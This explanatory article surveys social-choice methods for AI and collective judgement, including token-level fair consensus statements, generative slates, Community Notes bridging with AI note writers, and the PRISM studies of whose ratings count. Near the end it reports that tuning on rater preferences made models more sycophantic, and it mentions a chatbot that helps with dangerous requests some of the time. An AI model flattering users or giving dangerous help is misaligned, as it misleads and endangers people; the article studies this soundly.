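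Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. One method they suggest, and used in their test, is to write each statement from the point of view of a randomly drawn voter. However, a proportional veto helps a minority only if the source often writes compromises. If every speed-limit rater's statement were simply their favourite, the model would write A 60% of the time and D 40% of the time. The minority would then prefer only 40% of the drafts to A, too few to block it. The majority would prefer 60% of the drafts to each of B, C and D, enough to block all three. The core would contain only A, the same choice as majority rule.

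### Fairness during the writing

When people vote on finished drafts, the language model still determines which drafts they can choose from. Blair and Larson make this objection in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, and propose applying the fairness rule to each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it. The possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. A separate language model represents each participant and is prompted with that participant's opinion. A participant's utility for a complete statement is the probability that their model would write it.

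Their first method produces a lottery over statements. The lottery p is in the ex-ante core if no group S can find another lottery p′ such that

(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every member i of S

with at least one member strictly better off. Here Uᵢ is person i's expected utility, and "ex ante" means before the draw. The idea is that a group with 40% of the people can claim 40% of the probability and spend it on whatever statements it likes.

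Suppose each speed-limit rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite statement and 0 from the rest. Always writing A is not in the core, because the minority gets 0 and could get 0.4 by putting its share on D. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance and D a 40% chance is in the core, because neither camp can do better with its own share.

The lottery with the highest Nash welfare (the product of everyone's expected utilities) is always in the ex-ante core, and a standard optimization method can find it. Blair and Larson then convert this lottery into probabilities for each next token. If the utilities are the ratings in the speed-limit table, their method produces B every time instead of splitting between A and D. B gives the majority 6 and the minority 4. The 60–40 lottery between A and D would give them only 4.6 and 3.4 on average, so all five raters do better with B.

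Applying the method to real text is difficult because it has to consider every possible statement. Even with only two choices for each token, a text of 100 tokens could take more than 10³⁰ forms. The team tested the guarantee on a tree with 81 leaves. They suggest choosing several tokens at once to shrink the tree, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. They also prove that there is no limit to how much Nash welfare this pruning can lose, since it might remove the statements that everybody likes.

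To write a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the text that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. One version, beam search, extends several partial texts and keeps the four with the best worst-case scores. Another looks four tokens ahead before choosing each token. They tested both on three issues from the Habermas Machine's dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to simulate the participants.

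The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. They used the highest perplexity among the participants' models.

| Method | Average worst-case perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine's method, run on Llama | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine's original statement | 15.69 |

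Beam search had an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same measure to decide which texts to keep. The original Habermas Machine statements came from a different model, which may explain their high perplexity. The measure may also track agreement poorly. On survey data about abortion, Blair and Larson found that a statement's likelihood under a person's model was only weakly related to the rating that person gave it, although the relationship strengthened when the model saw more of the person's opinion. Text can be easy to predict because it is bland. The results show that the search does well on the measure it optimizes, but not that dissatisfied participants would prefer its statements. The team has no formal guarantee for a single statement.

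### Several statements in place of one

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write a slate, a small set of statements that together represent a population, so the group doesn't have to agree on one text. The process assigns each of the n people to one of the k statements, with the same number of people per statement, up to rounding.

Their standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. A slate violates it if a group of at least n/k people all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, but are all assigned to statements they rate below that level. This means that if a group is large enough to deserve its own statement, no possible statement should be clearly better for all its members than the ones they were assigned.

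The process builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement with the highest minimum rating among some group of n/k people, assigns those people to it, and repeats the search with the remaining people. For a slate of two speed-limit statements, it first writes A for raters 1 to 3, who all rate it 7, and then D for raters 4 and 5, who both rate it 7. The guarantee does not require D, because two raters are fewer than n/k, which is 2.5 here. A slate of A and B would also have satisfied it.

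The proof assumes that a model can perfectly answer two kinds of query. It must predict how any person would rate any statement and, harder still, write the best possible statement for a given number of people. If each writing query can include at most an eighth of the population, any process that guarantees representation needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the population. The proof of this limit uses populations in which nearly every small group has a statement that only its members like, which Fish and colleagues consider implausible for real opinions. If opinions have a simpler structure, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't grow with the population.

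In August 2024, the team tested the process by asking 100 people in the United States for their views on abortion and using GPT-4o to produce five statements. The model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a 7-point scale. GPT-4o was bad at finding people who might agree with one another, so the team used clustering for that step and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

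Three of the five statements clearly favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The team assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

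A much simpler method did nearly as well. When GPT-4o wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three gave a rating below "well". For each slate, the team also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the slate from the more complex process and nine for the simpler one, and a group would need 20 people to violate the guarantee. Much of the success therefore seems to come from offering five statements and matching people to them well, though the more complex process may do better when opinions are harder to summarize.

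### Sharing out the words

A slate that gives each statement equal space can mislead readers about how common each view is. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of a slate with one statement for each side when nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Their remedy is a word budget, which each group controls in proportion to its size. With 100 words for the speed limits, the majority would get 60 and the minority 40. The budget also strengthens the guarantee for raters 4 and 5, who can now insist on D if a version of it fits into 40 words.

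Boehmer and colleagues also drop the assumption that the model is perfect. Suppose it predicts ratings to within β points, and the statements it writes win at least a fraction γ of the best possible support. If it makes no other errors, a group can have a justified complaint only if it is at least 1/γ times the usual size and all its members are assigned to statements that fall more than 2β points short of the level they could have had. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the group must be at least a quarter larger than usual and the shortfall must be more than two points. They prove that no process can avoid the loss of 2β. This kind of guarantee is realistic, but a developer would have to know the model's largest errors to use it, and tests like the one on abortion measure average errors.

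They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each slate had about 160 words. GPT-4o estimated how satisfied each person would be with their statement, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows results for two of the four datasets. Violations are the share of 100 sampled alternative statements that would have given some group a justified complaint.

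| Method | Birth control reviews: mean score | Violations | Bowling Green: mean score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 19% | 3.54 | 5% |
| PROSE, five statements of any length | 3.05 | 31% | 2.76 | 22% |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 30% | 2.79 | 37% |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 65% | 3.06 | 13% |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 68% | 2.54 | 32% |

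PROSE had the highest average on all four datasets, and 14 of its 16 leads over the other methods were statistically significant. The version limited to five statements did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, which suggests that five statements were too few to cover the range of opinion. But scores around 3.5 are only in the middle of the scale, and no person rated the slates. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the statements, although it used a different procedure for each task, and the two procedures' ratings of the same statements correlated only weakly.

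Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model's predictions. Participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation. This would catch a slate that leaves out a sizeable group, provided someone in the group has written down what its members want.

### Keeping the split in a trained model

A developer can apply the same idea to training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted collection of reward functions and trains a separate language model on each function. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the speed-limit raters, a function with weight 0.6 that ranks the statements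 A, B, C, D and another with weight 0.4 that ranks them in reverse would exactly match the raters' split on all six pairs, which no single Bradley–Terry model can do.

The method needs neither the raters' identities nor predefined groups, so it is easy to apply to existing data. But matching the split on every pair doesn't ensure that the functions correspond to views people hold. For example, if 20% of a population ranks the statements A, B, C, D and the other 80% is spread evenly over all 24 possible rankings, every pair again splits 60–40. A collection of functions calibrated to the two speed-limit camps would fit this population perfectly, although hardly anyone in it shares the second camp's ranking.

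*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* accounts for this uncertainty by using pairwise comparisons to work out which divisions of the population are possible. It then trains one model whose answers reflect the groups in proportion to their size. People whose favourite statement is A prefer it in every comparison, so in the speed-limit data they can make up at most 60% of the raters. By the same reasoning, each of the other three groups can make up at most 40%. The data are consistent with a 60–40 split between A and D, but also with 40% for A and 20% for each of the others, as in the imagined population. An adjustable setting lets the developer move from proportional answers towards always giving the Condorcet winner, which here is A.

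### When to use one statement and when to use several

A group needs a shared statement when it has to make a single decision. A council can't leave the speed limits alone and also lower them everywhere, so a slate of A and D would only postpone its decision. Choosing between the two at random would be proportional, but all five people would be better off with B, judging by their own ratings.

A slate is more useful for showing what people think. A and D would show the council what each camp wants, and their lengths would show how large each camp is. B alone would hide that two of the five raters want lower limits everywhere. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that syntheses of public opinion can reveal both hidden consensus and conflicts that no wording will resolve. They want such texts to guide a group's thinking without binding the group. A slate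 of favourites also leaves something out, because A and D don't show that all five raters somewhat agree with C. A council could ask for the slate first, to learn what the disagreement is about, and then look for a compromise in the proportional veto core.

A chatbot asked whether speed limits should be lowered can accommodate raters who disagree by describing the main positions in one answer. But when asked for help with something dangerous, it has to help or refuse. If 40% of raters want it to help, a model that helps 40% of the time is proportional. However, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting the help at least once, so the preference of the 60% who wanted a refusal would have almost no effect.

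## Agreement across opposed camps

X, formerly Twitter, uses Community Notes to decide whether to show a correction beneath a disputed post. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The algorithm is meant to show a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Researchers call this way of selecting content "bridging".

Bridging is different from high average approval. Suppose one camp has 90 people and the other has 10. If everyone in the larger camp approves a statement and everyone in the smaller camp rejects it, the statement has 90% approval but doesn't bridge. A statement that 60% of each camp approves has only 60% approval overall but bridges much better. Bridging also differs from protecting the least satisfied rater, because a single dissenter within a camp can't stop a statement from bridging.

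### Approval in every cluster

Polis, an open-source website for large consultations, identifies camps from people's votes (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the comments of others. The software places each voter on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the votes vary most. It then divides the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that best separates people. Participants don't have to name a party, and the software doesn't analyse the text of the comments.

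For each cluster g and comment c, Polis estimates the rate of agreement and multiplies the rates of all the clusters:

P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agree) / (2 + number in g who voted)

consensus(c) = product of P(g, c) over all clusters g

The added 1 and 2 set the rate to one half before anybody has voted, and keep a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) and other sources call it group-informed consensus.

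To apply this to the speed-limit example, we can count a rating of 5 or more as agreement and treat the majority and minority as the clusters.

| Statement | Majority's rate | Minority's rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| B | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| C | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| D | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.15 |

C wins easily. A and B tie because the minority's neutral 4 for B counts the same as its 1 for A. The lead of A and B over D comes only from the smoothing, and in larger camps with the same opinions all three would score close to zero. (Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of participants, so five raters serve only to show the arithmetic.)

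Each cluster, however small, contributes one factor to the product, so the score depends heavily on which clusters the software finds. Suppose 60, 30 and 10 people hold three different outlooks, and everyone approves a comment except the group of 10. The comment scores 0.08 if the software puts those 10 people in their own cluster, and 0.73 if it merges them with the 30.

Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to consult the public on whether to allow Uber. After moderation, the data covered 1,238 participants and 98 comments. The participants formed two clusters, one for Uber and one against. The clusters disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. The anti-Uber cluster rejected a comment that taxi drivers have bad manners, but agreed that taxi services could improve. Much of the common ground therefore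 depended on how people phrased a point.

The map's two dimensions captured only 28% of the variation in votes, so it simplified the participants' views considerably. Moderators removed about half of the comments as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias. Developers have since used Polis to help write a language model's constitution, which the next section covers.

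### How Community Notes accounts for viewpoint

Community Notes has no clusters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, explain how it places each rater and each note on one continuous scale of viewpoint. A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", with 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

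r̂(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(u) is how lenient the rater is, and i(n) is the note's own helpfulness. The factors f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

The algorithm looks for the values that minimize the squared errors of these predictions plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of μ and of each i, but only 0.03 times the square of each f. Because the penalty on f is smaller, the fit explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible. A note's own term, i(n), becomes large only when raters with different viewpoints approve of the note. Under the 2022 rules, X showed a note if i(n) was at least 0.40 and marked it as not helpful if i(n) was at most −0.08. Notes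 in between stayed hidden with the label "needs more ratings".

Suppose that μ + i(u) is 0.3 for every rater, and that f(u) is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. With these values fixed, least squares gives the following results for four notes with ten ratings each.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note's own term i(n) | Note's viewpoint f(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on the left, all helpful | 100% | 0.12 | −0.58 |
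| Nine on the left helpful, one on the right not | 90% | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Five on the left helpful, five on the right not | 50% | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Four out of five helpful on each side | 80% | 0.49 | 0 |

X would show only the last note. For the first note, either quality or viewpoint could explain the ratings, and the fit attributes five times as much to viewpoint because the penalties are unequal. The second and third notes get the same score despite very different approval rates, because in both cases the left approves and the right doesn't.

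With the same settings, and with a rating of 4 counted as "somewhat helpful", speed-limit statement C scores 0.68, B scores 0.44, and A and D each score 0.19, so both compromises, B and C, would pass. If 4 counted as "not helpful", B would fall to 0.19 and only C would pass.

### Effects on readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys that randomly showed Twitter users a potentially misleading post with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. Notes chosen because at least 84% of raters found them helpful reduced agreement by 22%. A second survey, in April 2022, found a 26% reduction for the algorithm's notes. The team had used the first survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% is probably an overestimate, although the second survey's lower threshold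 for including notes may also explain some of the difference.

The notes had no significant effect when the survey asked whether the post was accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people reject a post's specific claim but still call the post accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

Choosing notes by bridging raised their perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, compared with the simpler ways of choosing. Even with bridging, only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

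In a separate randomized test on the live platform, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. Later studies by outside researchers also found large effects, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

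These benefits are limited to posts that display a note. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 only about one in ten posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, giving figures of both 9% and 12.5%. Notes reduce spread once they appear, but they often miss the early stage when posts spread fastest, according to a Nature Communications study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, described in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

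The rule may also have changed the contributors. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared contributors and notes before and after bridging began in March 2022. Both became less ideologically divided, while raters' leniency and the quality of notes stayed about the same. Contributors may have learned to write for both sides because a partisan note no longer had much chance of appearing. But much else about the platform changed over the same period, so the rule may not have caused the decline in polarization.

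### Notes by language models

De and colleagues thought many notes fail because their tone is partisan or because each contains only part of the useful information. They used GPT-4o-mini to merge the existing notes on a post into 100 candidate "Supernotes". A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each candidate, and the Community Notes formula combined the predictions into a score. The system resembles the one Bakker and colleagues built to write consensus statements, but it uses a bridging score instead of average agreement.

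The team recruited 42 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate from the same language model 61.5% of the time, so choosing candidates by predicted bridging helped, in addition to merging notes.

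The test favoured Supernotes in one respect, because the team used only posts on which their own model scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above its rival. When they calculated scores from the participants' ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and existing notes 0.24, both below the threshold for display. These low scores don't necessarily mean the Supernotes failed, because each note had only about five ratings and the formula's penalty keeps scores low when there are few ratings.

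X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since September 2025, while people still rate the notes. Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on the platform for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The system used one model to search for evidence and another to decide whether a note was needed and write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

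They report that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, but the lead was much smaller on the right. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The curve they fitted across the political spectrum puts human notes ahead among raters far enough to the right. An AI writer could therefore raise its average rating by gaining mostly among neutral and left-leaning raters, without getting any better at bridging opposed camps.

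X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters said more often of AI notes than of human ones that they cited good sources, but also that the notes weren't needed, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

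X now runs its own AI writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues. The daily number of notes shown rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, though other changes may have contributed. X trained one of the writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful. Other models discard drafts that are unlikely to succeed and delete published proposals that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

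This saves volunteers' time, since the X writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings. It also leads the writer to skip posts on which it predicts no agreement. In the largest feed of candidate posts, its filter removed about a quarter of the posts on which a human-written note had succeeded. Human writers can still cover these posts, and 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

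X has also introduced Collaborative Notes, which AI and human contributors write together. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* quotes X as saying that an AI drafts a note at a user's request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. The AI keeps revising until the note has a stable "helpful" status or two weeks have passed, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

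### Which divide the algorithm finds

The Community Notes algorithm infers which camps to bridge by finding the single scale that best explains the ratings. In practice, this scale closely follows the division between left and right. The model has no separate scale for other disagreements, so it treats them as differences in quality or as noise.

Suppose 45 raters are on the left, 45 are on the right, and 10 belong to a third camp whose ratings put it at zero on the scale. With the settings used above, a note that everyone except the third camp finds helpful scores 0.60, which is high enough for X to show it. If the right objects instead of the third camp, the note scores 0.25. The third camp's objections count as ten ordinary votes, while the right's count as evidence that the note fails to bridge left and right.

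Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, find that real raters also differ on a second scale, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding this scale to the model improved its predictions of ratings it hadn't seen, while a third scale added little. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided raters politically, the share that X published fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement on the second scale grew.

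So a note that divides people by their trust in institutions is already less likely to appear, because the disagreement lowers the note's own term. But this protection depends on how many raters are on each side. If 85 of 100 raters trust institutions and find a note helpful, and the other 15 reject it, the note scores 0.55, provided left and right are equally represented in both groups. On this second divide, the algorithm works much more like an ordinary vote. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore recommend a model that can bridge more than one divide.

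The designers tried a second factor in 2022. It reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, which they judged too small a gain to justify a model that was harder to interpret and replicate. They expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew.

People outside the main camps can also lose influence before the final scores are calculated. The 2022 algorithm fitted the model once, gave notes provisional labels, and removed raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters and ratings. Filtering raters by agreement is a reasonable defence against careless or malicious ones, but it can also remove people who sincerely object to notes that both main camps like.

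Andreou and Sirivianos find that fewer of the notes from small language communities appear because they receive fewer ratings, not because the rule treats them differently. They suggest recruiting more raters in those languages.

### Accurate notes that one side rejects

The formula has no term for accuracy, so a note that the left finds helpful and the right doesn't gets the same score whether it is true or false. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, repeats the criticism that bridging favours topics on which users can agree and may neglect contentious claims that can be verified as true or false. A researcher who built an AI note writer for the US midterm elections reports the same difficulty in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Raters did not always let accurate, neutrally worded corrections appear.

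It's hard to tell how many accurate notes are lost this way. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study looked at notes that raters found helpful, not the ones that never appeared. Besides disagreement, a lack of ratings can keep notes hidden. Of the notes still labelled "needs more ratings" in June 2026, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings effectively required for display.

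Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics. They said that in practice it had produced good notes on contentious political and health questions, but they didn't measure how many good notes on such questions it had missed. They chose to accept some missed notes because they thought showing bad ones would do more harm to the community and the platform's reputation.

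They also reply that the alternatives have trouble earning trust, citing a survey in which about 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which several of the designers co-wrote, argues that both AI and people should write notes, but only people should decide which ones to show. It warns that AI notes could otherwise become another form of top-down fact-checking that lacks broad trust.

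Better writing can help some of these notes win agreement from both sides. Supernotes are one example. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals did, and politically diverse pairs did better on Republican-leaning posts. Better wording works when one side objects to a note's tone or omissions. If that side disputes the fact itself, a writer can satisfy it only by weakening the correction.

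## Whose agreement counts

In the 2022 version of Community Notes, only volunteers who passed its filters influenced the final scores. Any method of combining judgments needs a list of people whose judgments count, and changing the list can change the result as much as changing the rule. Suppose two more raters join the speed-limit group and give the same ratings as the minority. Nobody has changed their mind, but four raters now want lower limits everywhere and three want to leave them alone.

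| Rule | Choice with five raters | Choice with seven raters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, Borda or Schulze | A | D |
| Highest mean or Nash welfare | B | C |
| Proportional veto core | B | C |
| Highest minimum | C | C |
| Polis's product across clusters | C | C |

The majority winner changes from one camp's favourite to the other's. The last two rules still choose C because they depend on which views are present and very little on how many people hold them. However, a single new rater who gives harsh scores could change the minimum rule's choice.

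A developer has to decide whom to ask, which questions to ask them, how much weight each person gets, and who picks the rule for combining their preferences. These decisions overlap, because counting rater 4's vote three times has the same effect on a majority vote as adding two raters who agree with rater 4.

### Decisions that come before the vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides such decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers find out what those views are), and aggregation (how they combine them). He argues that designers must settle all three before the process begins and can't "let the AI figure it out". Even a vote on who may vote needs an initial electorate. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

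How people's views are measured can matter as much as whose views are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies on how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6%, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains don't matter at all. Much of the spread appears to come from the researchers' methods. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A self-driving car that copied her driving would go fast, while one that followed her stated opinion would go slowly.

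Baum concludes that the ethical case for social choice in AI is weak, because designers who hope to avoid imposing their own values impose some anyway. This is a good argument against the view that a vote removes the need for ethical judgment, but a weaker one against consulting people. A designer who chooses the voters still controls much less than one who writes the answers, and outsiders can examine and contest the choice of voters.

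Conitzer and colleagues start from a similar list of unavoidable choices and argue that social choice theory should guide them. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, more widely accepted, and more accurate on factual questions, where a varied group is less likely to overlook something. In considering whom to ask, they start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. If developers can't ask them all, they could use methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, let stakeholders elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone else.

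Feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about what people want, and usable in training. Comments in a text box meet the first two conditions but are hard to train on. Sorting answers alphabetically is easy and usable, but it reveals nothing about anyone's values.

Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways to add an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. In the simpler one, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In the other, the developer trains a model to predict a rater's score for an answer from the rater's characteristics. The developer then predicts scores for a large set of imagined people whose characteristics match those of the stakeholder population, and combines the scores with a welfare function. This second method separates the people who supply labels from the people whose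 views count. If the predictions were accurate, a developer whose raters split three to two could still weight each camp by its share of the population.

### Who might have a say

Developers have mostly relied on hired raters, who are easy to find and can learn to apply written instructions consistently. Their pay also gives them a reason to read carefully. These are strong reasons to use them to check whether a summary is accurate. They are much weaker reasons to use them to judge an answer about blasphemy in a country where none of them lives, since the developer chose them mainly because they were available.

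Users know what they asked for and have to live with the answer, but it may affect other people too. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns from its occupants, who gain from speed while everyone else suffers the pollution. A study he cites found that a car's energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13% depending on how its makers program it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and they soon taught it to post obscenities.

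A sample that matches a country's census resembles an electorate, and its members live under the same laws. But people in other countries use the same language models, so a sample of Americans would decide how a model answers Kenyans.

A global sample avoids that objection but makes it harder to decide how to weight the raters. If each person counts equally, about a third of the sample comes from India and China, while counting each country equally gives Iceland as much influence as India. Either way, people far away could outvote a small community on how a model describes that community's history or religion.

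One argument for asking the people a model affects is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, add that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. However, some of those affected can't take part. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, and that future generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive now. He also considers farm animals, whose treatment may one day depend on robots that learn their values from humans. The designer would have to choose who speaks for all of these. The designer may also be unable to identify those affected in advance, because who is affected depends on what the model ends up doing.

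Experts have the best claim when a question has a correct answer. Giving their judgments more weight violates anonymity, the requirement that swapping two people's ballots leaves the result unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that democratic norm should apply to AI. But expertise on facts doesn't settle what to value. A traffic engineer can estimate how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent, but has no special authority on how much extra travel time preventing them is worth. Expertise in ethics may not help either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

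Any of these groups will probably include people whose preferences are hostile to others. Suppose ten raters all give a neutral reply a 4. Nine of them give a joke about an ethnic minority a 5, and the tenth, who belongs to that minority, gives it a 1. The joke has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.0. The minimum rule picks the neutral reply, but it would give the same protection to a bigot who rated every respectful answer 1. No rule that uses only the ratings can distinguish between the two objections.

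A designer could exclude antisocial people, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. Baum objects that someone then has to define who is antisocial, and that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed a great deal. Harsanyi, the economist who defended average utility, proposed leaving out antisocial preferences such as malice while still counting the person's other preferences. This seems better, because a person with one hateful opinion may have reasonable views on speed limits. But the designer must still judge which preferences are antisocial before anyone votes.

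### How much the choice of raters matters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured how much results depend on the raters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100. They asked participants to have a third of their conversations about something controversial and another third about their own values. The sample was unusually diverse for this kind of data, but every participant spoke English and worked through Prolific. Two census-matched samples of 300, from the United Kingdom and the United States, made up about 40% of the participants, although those countries have about 5% of the world's people.

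The models' ranking changed with the raters' location and the topic of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not when participants could choose any topic, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some regional differences may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people from the whole pool barely separated the top ten models.

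The team then simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the team calculated how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose poorly. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people chose better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels.

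The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. That conclusion is reasonable, but a model that is the first choice of 45% of people in a field of four could still win a majority against each of the other three in two-way votes.

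Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to test whether people prefer a model tuned to their own past ratings over one tuned to everyone's. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Participants also talked to the original model and to a version given a description of them in its prompt, without knowing which model was which.

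After seeing one answer from each model, participants preferred the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the version with a description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original on a 100-point scale. Individual tuning added only another 1.5 points.

Pooling a diverse group's judgments may therefore leave each person only slightly worse off, at least in ordinary conversation. But the result has other possible explanations. The original participants had given an average of about 46 ratings each, which may be too few to learn a person's values. Part of both tuned models' advantage comes from their longer answers. A pooled model can also adapt somewhat to individuals, because people with different values tend to ask different questions.

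A more representative sample won't correct for a taste that most people share. According to another AI model's scores, tuning made the models more sycophantic (by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale) and more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.63). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that showed more of these traits, even after the team controlled for length.

How preferences were measured also mattered. Participants usually said they would pay most for the model they rated highest. But their explicit judgments matched their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

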